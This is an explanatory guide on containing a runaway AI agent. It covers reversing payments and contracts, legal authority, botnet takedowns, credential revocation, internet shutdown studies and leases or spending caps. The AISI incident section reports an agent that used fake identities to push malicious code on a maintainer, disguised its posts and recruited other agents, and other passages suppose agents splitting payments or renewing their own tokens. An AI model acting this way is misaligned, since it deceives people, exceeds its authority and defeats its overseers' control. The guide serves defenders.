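|---|---|---|---|
| Settled wire, $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0, and a refund by wire can't come back |
| Unsettled batch, $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 before 5 p.m. on Monday | $250,000, but only while ACH is closed |
| Scheduled at the bank, $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 until the bank accepts the order | $0, because it stays on the bank's books |
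| Contract, $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $0, because nobody can readily close Ethereum |
| Total | $0 | Up to $400,000 | $250,000 for a time |

Cutting the agent's access saves none of this money, though it may prevent another million from leaving.

If the firm calls the bank on Monday afternoon, it can keep $400,000. If it waits until Tuesday morning, the batch will have gone out and the firm can count on keeping only $150,000. By Thursday, that money will be gone too. Staff should deal with the batch first because it has the nearest deadline, although they may want to start with the wire because it is the largest sum.

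Closing ACH on Monday evening would hold the $250,000 until the network reopened, but it would also delay wages and bill payments across the country. Authorities would be unlikely to do that for one firm's payment.

The firm can then ask its bank to try to recall the wire, preferably the same day, before the recipient moves the money. The firm has ten days to persuade the issuer of USDC to freeze the coins in the contract, which would probably require a court order or a request from the police. A freeze would keep the $200,000 from the recipient but wouldn't return it to the firm unless the issuer also agreed to replace the coins.

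## Do contracts and orders an AI agent placed earlier still go ahead?

Usually they do. A contract is between the firm and the other side and does not depend on the software that arranged it, so the firm still owes whatever it owed before the cut. The people doing the work may not need the agent either. In the invented case, the supplier went on cutting metal because nobody had phoned to cancel.

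A firm that wants to get out of such a deal can argue that the deal never bound it, or that a later event excuses it from performing. If neither argument works and the contract gives no right to cancel, the firm has to persuade the other side to call off the deal, or break the contract and pay for the breach.

### How software can commit a firm

In most of the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows programs to make contracts without people. Under section 14, as enacted in Massachusetts (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent is any program that acts without human review, so the term covers an ordinary online shop as well as an AI system. A program can also make a contract with a person, such as someone who clicks a button knowing that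 this will complete the purchase. The intention that contract law normally requires comes from the people who programmed and used the software.

Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. A similar federal rule also applies in New York, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

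Under the Act, a message normally counts as received once it enters the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has read it. This matters if the agent had only made an offer when staff cut it off. The firm can generally withdraw an offer until the supplier accepts it, but an acceptance that arrives in the agent's unattended mailbox may already have formed the contract. Staff therefore need to look for unanswered offers as well as confirmed orders.

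The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a similar set of rules, which the United Nations commission on trade law approved in 2024 for countries to adopt. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. It treats an AI system as a tool with no will or legal personality. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, whatever the system does counts as the action of the person who used it to do that. An unexpected result is not enough on its own to change this.

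An optional article lets the user avoid being bound by an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a small workshop buys 200 bolts every month and its agent suddenly orders 200,000. A supplier who has dealt with the workshop for years would probably have to ask before relying on that order, while a new supplier might have no reason to ask.

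Air Canada more directly denied responsibility for its software in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

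In *Moffatt*, the tribunal decided that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its information. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. The case therefore doesn't prove that a company must honour whatever its AI promises, though people often cite it for that. It does suggest that a firm will get little sympathy if it blames the software.

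The detailed rules are still being written. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers firms standard terms for deals made by automated systems, but it is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

### Authority that outlasts the cut

When a human buyer leaves a firm, the contracts they made remain in force, provided they had authority when they made them. It is harder to say what happens if the buyer keeps making deals after the firm has dismissed them.

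The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the firm has told it, that the firm wants it to act. This authority ends when the agent has notice that the firm has revoked it. An agent has apparent authority if outsiders reasonably believe, because of something the firm said or did, that the agent acts for the firm. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the firm.

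Suppose staff cut off a purchasing agent on Monday but miss a copy that can still send email from the firm's purchasing address. On Wednesday, the copy orders more parts from a regular supplier. If a human buyer had placed the order, the firm would probably have to pay, because it had led the supplier to treat messages from that address as orders. The firm could have prevented this by calling the supplier on Monday, but not by sending an internal memo that the supplier would never see.

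It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and software is not a person. Its definition of apparent authority is slightly wider and covers an "agent or other actor", but it was written with people in mind. UNCITRAL leaves the law of agency as it is and links the system's actions directly to whoever uses the system. The tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't treat the chatbot as an agent either. None of these sources applies the rule about lingering authority to an AI system that has been cut off.

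A court could reach much the same result without calling the software an agent. Under a separate rule in the Restatement, a person who never gave anyone authority can still be liable for a deal. The rule applies if someone else justifiably relied on the belief that the deal was on that person's behalf, and the person either carelessly caused the belief or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A firm that knows its supplier is still filling orders from a runaway copy and says nothing would be in a weak position under either rule.

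### What happened when a platform reversed the trades

In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled against Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange operator that had reversed contracts made by software in its dispute with B2C2. B2C2 traded on the exchange with a program that needed little human attention.

On April 13, 2017, the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed its own buy and sell orders. That program had supplied about 98% of the market-making trades, which ensure other users always have somebody to trade with. It stopped placing new orders, and the available offers gradually ran out. By April 19, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

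The best price came from B2C2. Its program normally calculated prices from other orders on the exchange. Its designer had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so that the program would keep running if those orders disappeared. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The exchange settled the trades at once. The next day, a Quoine executive noticed them and had them reversed.

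B2C2 sued, and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld its claim for breach of contract in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a warning elsewhere on its website that it might cancel trades at aberrant prices, but the trial judge found that the warning had never become part of the contract. The appeal court agreed that no term, written or implied, let Quoine cancel the trades on its own.

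Quoine also argued that the buyers had made a mistake, since they would never knowingly have paid 250 times the market price. A mistake of this kind can undo a contract if the other side knew about it and took advantage. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges asked what the program's designer had known from when he wrote it until the trades. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running, and the argument failed because the trial judge accepted that he had never seen trades at that price as a real possibility.

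Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges formed the majority. The trial judge had refused to order the return of the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. That left B2C2 with a claim for damages.

The ruling would be harder to apply to a language model. The majority relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it could determine a program's purpose from what its designer had in mind. Nobody programs a language model in advance with the prices it will offer, and the people who trained it may never have heard of the firm using it. But the court also considered what the person running a program learns before the contract is made. An operator who discovers that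 an agent is exploiting somebody's mistake, and leaves it running to collect the profit, might lose the deal.

If a platform's terms don't allow it to reverse an AI agent's deals in an emergency, reversing one can make the platform liable to the other party, who may have done nothing wrong. Knight Capital's trades became binding before anyone at the firm understood them.

### Does the cut excuse the firm?

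Contracts often contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party if an event outside its control, such as a flood or a war, prevents it from doing what it promised. Under English law, a contract can also end through frustration, when an unforeseen event makes performance impossible or radically different from what was agreed. US law has a similar rule for performance that becomes impracticable.

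A firm that has cut off its own purchasing agent will struggle to get out of its contracts on any of these grounds. A buyer mainly has to accept the goods and pay for them, and somebody else at the firm can do both. The firm also chose to cut the agent off. In a Canadian case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1935, a fishing company had hired a trawler that needed a licence. The company asked for five licences, received three, and gave them to other boats. The judges held that it still had to pay for the trawler because its own choice had left the boat without a licence.

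The argument is stronger when the agent was supposed to do the work. Suppose a firm has promised to translate 50 technical manuals by Friday and shuts down its AI translator on Wednesday. The work stops, but the firm could hire human translators, and extra cost alone rarely excuses anyone. If the government had ordered the shutdown of every copy of that model, the firm would have a better case, because it hadn't chosen the shutdown. Even then, the result could depend on the wording of the clause and on whether the firm's own carelessness had led to the order. Many clauses also don't excuse a failure to pay, so a firm whose account was frozen would still owe the money.

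UNCITRAL leaves these questions to each country's existing contract law. There seems to be no reported ruling yet on whether an emergency shutdown of an AI system excuses performance, so a firm should assume it doesn't.

### Orders from a customer who doesn't exist

If a firm told its agent to buy parts and the agent ordered them in the name of an invented company to get a better price, the firm is probably still bound. UNCITRAL's test is who has the strongest link to the action, taking into account who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, and none of these depends on the name on the order.

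The answer is less clear if the agent went far outside its task. For example, a firm might ask an agent to test its network security, and the agent might hire a stranger to visit another company's office. The firm did not use the agent for that purpose and gains nothing from the visit. The stranger can't easily rely on apparent authority either, because they had never heard of the firm. They might still argue that the firm was careless to deploy the agent.

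If an agent is running on a stolen machine for its own ends, its contracts may bind nobody. A human who makes a contract on behalf of a company that doesn't exist is usually personally liable for it, but software is not a legal person and owns nothing a court could seize. A supplier who delivered goods on credit would go unpaid unless somebody could trace the people responsible for the agent.

None of this stops the supplier from starting work, because it doesn't know that its customer is invented. If the agent paid in advance, the supplier has little commercial reason to ask questions. There is no real customer to cancel the order, so the police, or whoever discovers the agent, would have to ask the supplier to stop. A supplier still waiting for payment should be fairly easy to persuade, since it would now know that no payment is coming.

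### People who can finish without the agent

A person with complete instructions can carry on after the AI is cut off, much as code it set up in advance does, but people can change their minds. They may also notice a problem that a program would not detect.

How easily someone else can stop an AI agent's earlier contracts and orders depends on whom the people carrying them out answer to. A laboratory that has received a sample and a test order will normally run the test and send the results to the address on the form. But it has managers, safety rules and perhaps a licence to protect, so a credible warning should at least make it pause. A courier who already has the parcel needs only the address to deliver it. Courier companies usually take instructions from the sender, so a buyer who wants a parcel turned back may have to ask the supplier to arrange it. A worker hired through an online platform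 may have already accepted a task, with the payment set aside. The platform can cancel the job, but the worker may finish it before seeing the cancellation.

Someone who helps because the agent persuaded them is harder to stop, since there is no contract to cancel and no employer to contact. The firm has to find this person and convince them that they were deceived, and the agent may have warned them that someone would call to say this.

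An AI agent tried to persuade real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, using seven models with open internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

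In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer, who is in charge of the code, has to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer, who eventually refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

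The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected a trick and opened the code in a sandbox. An agent also left public notes inviting other agents to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

The unauthorised activity began on July 25, 2026. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and within an hour had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. This prevented more messages but couldn't recall those already sent. If the maintainer had still been undecided, the proposal would have stayed open, and the maintainer could have approved it with one click, even with no agent running. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted.

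AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. Its test was unusual because it had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and some tasks were misconfigured so that they seemed impossible to solve by the intended route. AISI can't yet say when the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The incident is good evidence that an agent can try to recruit people without being told to, but much weaker evidence that people will go along, since the most serious attempts failed. AISI warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being alert.

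### An order for custom parts

Suppose an agent orders 200 custom brackets on day 1 for $20,000. Delivery is due on day 10, and payment is due 30 days after that. The supplier buys $6,000 of metal on day 2. From day 4 to day 8 it makes 40 brackets a day, at a cost of $1,200 a day, and on day 9 it spends $500 to ship them. Its costs come to $12,500, so it expects a profit of $7,500. The firm cuts the agent off on day 3.

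The contract doesn't allow the firm to cancel, so cancelling would be a breach. In the US and England, the firm would then owe roughly

price − costs the supplier avoids − what the supplier can get for the metal or parts

The unused metal would fetch $5,000. Nobody else wants the brackets, so all 200 would fetch only $1,000 as scrap.

| What the firm does | Brackets made | Costs avoided | Resale value | Cost to the firm |
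|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels on day 3 | 0 | $6,500 | $5,000 | $8,500 |
| Cancels at the end of day 6 | 120 | $2,900 | $2,600 | $14,500 |
| Cancels at the end of day 8 | 200 | $500 | $1,000 | $18,500 |
| Refuses delivery on day 10 | 200 | $0 | $1,000 | $19,500, including $500 for the return |

Once production starts, each day of delay adds $2,000 to the bill. Even if the firm calls on day 3, the supplier can claim the profit it expected, though a supplier that values the firm's business might accept less.

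A clear notice also limits what the supplier can charge for later work. In 1924, a county in North Carolina told a company to stop building a bridge when the company had spent about $1,900. The company finished the bridge anyway and sued for more than $18,000. A US appeals court held in 1929 that the company could not recover the cost of work it had done after being told to stop. But US law lets a seller of goods finish a half-made product if that is a reasonable way to reduce the loss, so the firm should ask the supplier to confirm that it has stopped.

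The supplier may doubt a stranger who phones to say that the firm's purchasing account can't be trusted, since every earlier message about the order came from that account. If possible, somebody the supplier already knows should make the call. They should also say that the agent no longer acts for the firm, so that the supplier has no good reason to accept another order from a copy of the agent.

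Refusing delivery is the worst option financially. If the firm accepted the brackets, paid for them and sold them for scrap, it would lose $19,000, which is $500 less than it would lose by refusing them. Accepting them also makes sense if they are dangerous, because the firm can then lock them up or destroy them. If it refused them, they would go back to a supplier that might not know about the danger.

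The firm can refuse or accept the brackets only if the courier delivers them to its own address. If the agent gave the address of a storage unit it had rented, someone has to reach the supplier by day 9 or get the courier to hold the parcel on day 10. After that, anyone with a key to the unit can collect the brackets.

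## When does cutting the channel make the clean-up harder?

Most computer repair requires a working connection, and so does calling a supplier or a bank. Companies send security updates, password cancellations and removal commands over the same networks that attackers use to send orders, so a cut that stops the orders can also stop the repairs. Similarly, closing a payment network blocks refunds as well as new payments.

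Suppose an AI agent has left a program on 500 of a company's laptops. An administrator can send all of them a removal command within minutes while they are online, but if the company has disconnected them, a technician has to visit each one. At 15 minutes a laptop, that takes 125 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work for one person.

Blocking only the attacker's server avoids this problem, because the laptops stay online. But disconnecting them may be the only option if nobody knows which servers the attacker is using.

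### Cutting, sinkholing and taking over

A program that waits for orders usually contacts its operator's server at regular intervals. Defenders can cut this command channel by blocking the server or shutting it down. They can also redirect the channel to a sinkhole, a server they run that receives the traffic but sends no orders. Or they can take over the channel and send their own orders, such as one telling the program to delete itself.

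| | Cut | Sinkhole | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defenders need | A way to block the server | Control of the address the program contacts | Control of the address, a command the program will obey, and usually legal authority |
| What they learn | Little about who is infected | The internet addresses of machines that call in | The same addresses, and whether the command worked |
| What happens to the program | It stays on the machine | It stays on the machine | Defenders may be able to remove it |
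| What can go wrong | The program finds another server | Somebody else gains control of the address | A faulty command damages other people's machines |

None of these affects a program that never calls in.

### Conficker, six years after the sinkhole

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, hijacked Windows computers and joined them into a botnet, a network controlled by one operator. Each day it generated a new list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them. Defenders had to register or block every address on the list, because the attackers could send new orders by registering just one.

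A coalition called the Conficker Working Group began doing this in early 2009. It mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions that March let the attackers reach some of the machines. They installed a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines. In April, they used it to sell fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought.

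Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. The worm could spread without orders, and in the typical country infections did not peak until about the end of 2010, almost two years after the sinkhole began. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the records, though the attackers had abandoned the botnet years earlier.

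After the peak, infections in the median country fell by about 37% a year. The formula is

share remaining = e^(−0.009 × weeks)

At that rate, it takes 77 weeks for the number of infections to halve, and about 15% remain after four years.

Conficker slowed the clean-up by disabling Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocking access to security websites. The infected machines were online but had lost their usual sources of repair. The Working Group also could not send a removal command through the addresses it controlled, because Conficker accepted only files signed with its creators' secret key.

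Several countries had national programmes to warn owners and help them clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no measurable effect on the speed of clean-up. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

Providers may also have thought that a botnet without an operator was harmless, but many of the infected machines seem to have been open to other attackers. About 15% of the internet addresses seen in the sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. A stricter day-by-day comparison put the overlap at 6%. Both figures are surprisingly high, given how few computers had either infection.

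These machines were mostly online, so the Conficker case doesn't show how much disconnecting them would have slowed the clean-up. It suggests that keeping machines connected helps little unless somebody can use the connection to repair them. The sinkhole also missed infected machines behind firewalls that blocked their outgoing traffic, so cutting off a machine can hide it from the people trying to find it.

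### Using the attacker's channel for repairs

In January 2021, police from eight countries captured the servers of Emotet, a botnet whose operators let other criminals use it to install malware. US authorities had counted more than 1.6 million infected computers over the previous ten months. Police used the servers to send the infected computers a replacement for Emotet's normal update. The replacement made the computers report to police servers and was set to shut Emotet down on April 25, 2021, and stop it from starting with Windows.

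The police had put the removal of Emotet on a timer, so a computer that received the new module in February did not need a connection in April. If its owner had disconnected it before the module arrived, Emotet would have stayed on it.

The module did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, and some of the people behind the botnet remained free. In November 2021, a new version of Emotet appeared on computers infected with TrickBot, another botnet. The takeover still gave defenders about ten months without Emotet.

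PlugX, a spying program used by hackers sponsored by the Chinese government, took longer to remove. One version spread on USB drives, and all its known samples contacted a single internet address. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe how their employer, the French security company Sekoia, took control of that address in September 2023. Sekoia bought it for $7, according to The Record. SecurityWeek reports that more than 2.5 million internet addresses contacted it over six months, and 90,000 to 100,000 still did so each day.

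Whoever held the address could send commands to the infected machines, so if Sekoia had lost control of it, another attacker could have used the machines. But sending even a helpful command to somebody else's computer requires legal authority. Courthouse News reports that French police had control of the server by July 2024. Working with the FBI, they used PlugX's own functions to make it erase the files it had created, stop running and delete itself.

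The FBI first tested the commands to check that they would not affect anything else on the computers. According to the Justice Department, US courts then issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024 and the last expiring on January 3, 2025. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that a wider campaign in 10 countries sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses.

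Sekoia warned, in a passage quoted by Security Affairs, that even this method could not reach copies on networks isolated from the internet or on USB drives that nobody had plugged in. Isolation protected those copies from removal, and one forgotten drive could start the infection again.

The US part of the operation ended 16 months after Sekoia took over the address. A takeover is therefore unlikely to be ready in the first hours of an emergency. It is most useful when the immediate danger has passed and many infected machines belong to people who don't know about the infection.

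Defenders can also take over a channel and then close it. The FBI did this with routers that Russian military intelligence had been using through malware called Moobot, in an operation announced in February 2024. According to the Justice Department, the FBI used the malware to copy and delete stolen data and malicious files on the routers. It also changed their firewall settings to block remote management until the owners could regain control. The owners could reverse this change, so a mistake would have done less harm.

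Defenders could take over a program left by an AI agent in the same way if the program obeyed whoever controlled its channel. This would be less reliable against a full copy of the agent, because a copy with its own language model might ignore an order to delete itself or treat the order as a sign that defenders had found it.

### Repairing machines by hand

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an example of remote repair becoming impossible, though no attacker was involved. On July 19, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines were crashing at every startup, before they could download the correction.

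Some computers recovered after as many as 15 restarts because they stayed on just long enough to receive the fix. On many others, someone had to start the computer in a repair mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some firms had stored their keys on servers that had also crashed.

CrowdStrike prepared the correction in little more than an hour, but getting it onto the machines took most of a week. On July 25, the company reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online. If each of the 8.5 million machines had needed 15 minutes of manual work, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 person-years.

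A computer that has only lost its network connection still starts normally, so it should be easier to repair. But CrowdStrike's customers knew exactly which file to delete, whereas technicians dealing with an intrusion may have to search each machine for unknown programs or erase it and rebuild it from a clean copy, which takes much longer than 15 minutes.

### Revoking a credential that nobody can check

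Revoking a credential has no effect on a computer that doesn't receive notice of it. One kind of credential is a certificate, a digital identity card signed by an organisation that other computers trust. A computer can check the signature offline, but it needs a connection to find out whether the issuer has cancelled the certificate, either by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by querying the issuer's server.

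If it can do neither, it must follow a default rule. A system that fails open accepts the certificate anyway, so a thief can keep using it. One that fails closed refuses the certificate, which stops the thief but may also lock out the people trying to make repairs. Web browsers have often failed open because otherwise a fault at one certificate issuer could block access to many websites.

Suppose an agent has stolen a certificate that gives access to a factory's control system. The factory disconnects from the internet at noon on Monday, and the issuer revokes the certificate at 1 p.m. The control system can't download the updated list of revoked certificates, so it keeps using Monday morning's list, which is valid for seven days. A copy of the agent inside the factory might be able to use the revoked certificate for almost a week.

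Passwords and access tokens can have the same problem. Windows computers on company networks normally remember recent logins so that staff can work without a connection. If an administrator disables an account, a disconnected laptop may still accept the account's password. Many online services check an access token's signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires.

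The safest order is therefore to send out the revocation, confirm that the machines checking the credential have received it, and then disconnect them if necessary. Staff can still follow the advice to isolate an infected machine first if it has a dead-man trigger that reacts to a refused token, as long as they isolate only that machine and leave the machines that check its credentials online. They can't do this if they disconnect the whole site at once.

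### Shutting down the internet

Governments might consider shutting down the whole internet to contain an AI that had spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice. He assumed an emergency so serious that governments would accept great damage to stop the AI.

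He considered three methods. The table's first row refers to the routes that networks announce to one another so that traffic can cross between them. The second row refers to the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Exchange points are buildings where many networks connect.

| Method | What the US would have to control | How traffic might continue |
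|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes between networks | Nearly all the largest backbone providers, most of them probably based abroad | Smaller and private networks set up other routes |
| Shut down the root of the domain name system | 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the US | Computers use saved records or numerical addresses |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Sites among more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

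Vermeer thinks the domain name system may be the most practical target. Saved records would keep lookups working for a while, but most would probably fail after a day. People would then struggle to reach websites and services, while a capable AI might use numerical addresses instead. Attacking the system could therefore hamper the people doing the clean-up more than the AI.

He thinks the entire internet can't be physically disconnected quickly enough to be useful. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through. The side effects would be severe because finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and industrial equipment all depend on the internet.

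Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the AI but not remove it. Vermeer points out that people would then have to coordinate the removal without the internet. They couldn't send a patch to every affected site or easily share what one site had learned with another.

Isolated copies of the AI could still use any equipment they controlled, and copies in the same data centre could still work together. If one of them controlled a water plant, the plant's staff would have to deal with it without online access to outside experts.

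Vermeer suggests that defenders could first release specialised AI tools to find and remove the rogue AI, then shut down the internet to stop any remaining copies from spreading or coordinating. That order makes sense because the tools would need the network to reach infected machines. But nobody has shown that such tools would work, and they might get out of control themselves.

He also considers exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. This would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep responding. It might not work, could destroy the equipment needed for recovery, and might look to other countries like the start of a nuclear war.

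The paper is a preliminary analysis of an extreme case and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which may be enough if the AI has not spread far. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) think that shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward, technically, if it is confined to data centres, but may not be feasible at all if it has spread widely across personal computers.

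One proposal is to trace a rogue AI through its internet address. This is another reason to be careful about the order of steps, because once a copy is offline, it no longer sends the traffic that might reveal where it is. Investigators would want to save the connection records before a wide shutdown, if they had time.

### What officials wanted in an exercise

RAND also tested how people might respond to a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former US government officials. Participants played senior officials advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

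Before they knew who was behind the attack, participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down.

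Participants also wanted a faster way to identify the attacker, because the right response to an attack by China could rule out the right response to a rogue AI. Against a rogue AI, they would need China's help to secure networks. They also asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and for a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

In one run, participants pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telecommunications they needed to coordinate their response, so they would need another secure way to communicate. A broad internet shutdown would create a similar problem even if the AI had left those systems alone, because people would lose contact with many of the companies and foreign governments whose help they needed.

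The exercise shows what participants thought they would need, but not whether it would have worked. The scenario began with a very widespread attack, which made local measures look inadequate. Still, the request for targeted shutdowns is sensible, because a government that can isolate one data centre doesn't have to disconnect a whole region's hospitals.

### When to cut first anyway

Despite these drawbacks, cutting the channel first is often right. If an agent is copying customer records, every minute online may expose more people, and no later repair can make the records secret again. If it is controlling a machine live, it can see defenders preparing and delete evidence or move elsewhere before they act. Stopping either may justify the manual repairs that follow.

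Speed is the main argument for automatic cuts. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such a system could act before anyone had read the alert, but it could also disconnect machines before they received a revocation or a patch. A company would have to decide which kinds of alert justified that risk.

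With a spreading program, a simple calculation can help. Suppose the number of infected machines doubles every T hours, and defenders need D hours to prepare a removal command. They can disconnect the infected machines now and repair them all by hand. Or they can wait and send the command, but if it fails, they will have 2^(D/T) times as many machines to repair. If p is the chance that the command works on all of them, waiting reduces the expected manual work only when

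p > 1 − 2^(−D/T)

Suppose the command takes three hours to prepare. If infections double every three days, waiting saves work as long as the command has more than about a 3% chance of success. If they double every hour, the chance must be above 87.5%. These thresholds count only repair work. Any damage done by the extra infected machines is a further reason to cut early.

Some security software can block all of a computer's traffic except its connection to the company's security team, so the team can still search and repair the computer. But the software must already be installed, and an agent with administrator control might disable it. If the agent controls the server that sends out updates or removal commands, that server should be one of the first things to disconnect, since the agent could use it to install its own programs everywhere.

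The order of steps therefore depends on what the agent or its program is doing:

| Situation | First | Next | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is controlling a machine live | Isolate that machine | Revoke its credentials while other systems are online | Rebuild the machine by hand |
| Data is leaving | Block outgoing traffic, except to the security team if possible | Revoke any credentials the agent may have copied | Search for other copies and repair the machines |
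| A program is spreading quickly | Separate the affected networks from one another | Patch healthy machines and isolate infected ones | Reconnect networks one at a time |
| A program is waiting for orders and doing no other harm | Redirect its channel to a sinkhole | Use remote removal, with legal authority where needed | Close the channel and check for machines that were offline |
| A timer will soon start damage | Disconnect the machine from whatever it could damage | Remove the program or copy the files it threatens | Check other machines for the same timer |

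If staff suspect a dead-man trigger, they should first check which signal it depends on, because isolating the machine may set it off.

Staff who have already disconnected everything can still attach a few machines to a closed network that contains only a clean repair server, and block the machines from contacting one another. The server can then deliver patches, new credentials and an up-to-date list of revoked certificates without giving the agent a route to the internet. A technician might still have to connect each of the 500 laptops, but could repair 20 at a time.

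## What can be arranged beforehand so that a cut reaches further?

A machine that hasn't received notice of a revocation can still reject a credential once it expires, because it needs only a clock to check the date. Firms can set many of an AI agent's powers to expire in the same way unless somebody renews them. Firms can also delay the agent's payments and orders, so that staff have time to cancel them if the cut comes late.

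### Permissions that run out

Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed permissions of this kind in *Leases* (1989), for computers that keep their own copies of files from a shared server. The server gives a computer a lease on a file for a set period, during which nobody can change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses contact, the server waits until the lease runs out and then allows the change. Shorter leases reduce the wait but have to be renewed more often.

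For an AI agent, a lease could be a one-hour login to a supplier's ordering system. The firm keeps renewing the login while it wants the agent to work. When staff cut the agent off, they also stop the renewals, and within an hour the login fails for any copies of the agent they missed. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends time-limited credentials, which cloud services already offer.

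This doesn't work if the agent can renew its own permissions. Many login systems issue a short-lived token together with a longer-lived one that obtains replacements automatically. A copy holding both could renew its access every hour until somebody revoked the longer-lived token. The firm should therefore handle renewals on a system that the agent can't control.

A lapse can also do harm by interrupting a job. An agent that controls a pump may lose its permission while the pump is running at full speed, so the pump needs a safe setting to return to or a person who can take over.

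### Waiting periods, caps and escrow

A holding period delays the effect of an agent's instruction. In the earlier example of the custom brackets, cancelling two days after the order cost the firm $8,500. If the firm's software had held the order for three days before sending it, cancelling would have cost nothing. However, the brackets would normally arrive on day 13 instead of day 10.

If a firm holds only large payments, to avoid slowing down the rest, an agent can get around a $10,000 threshold by splitting $100,000 into 11 payments of about $9,091. A daily cap on what the agent can spend without a hold limits this. With a cap of $20,000, two of the payments go through at once and the others have to wait. The cap has to apply to the whole account, because ten copies of the agent with separate $20,000 caps could spend $200,000 a day without a hold.

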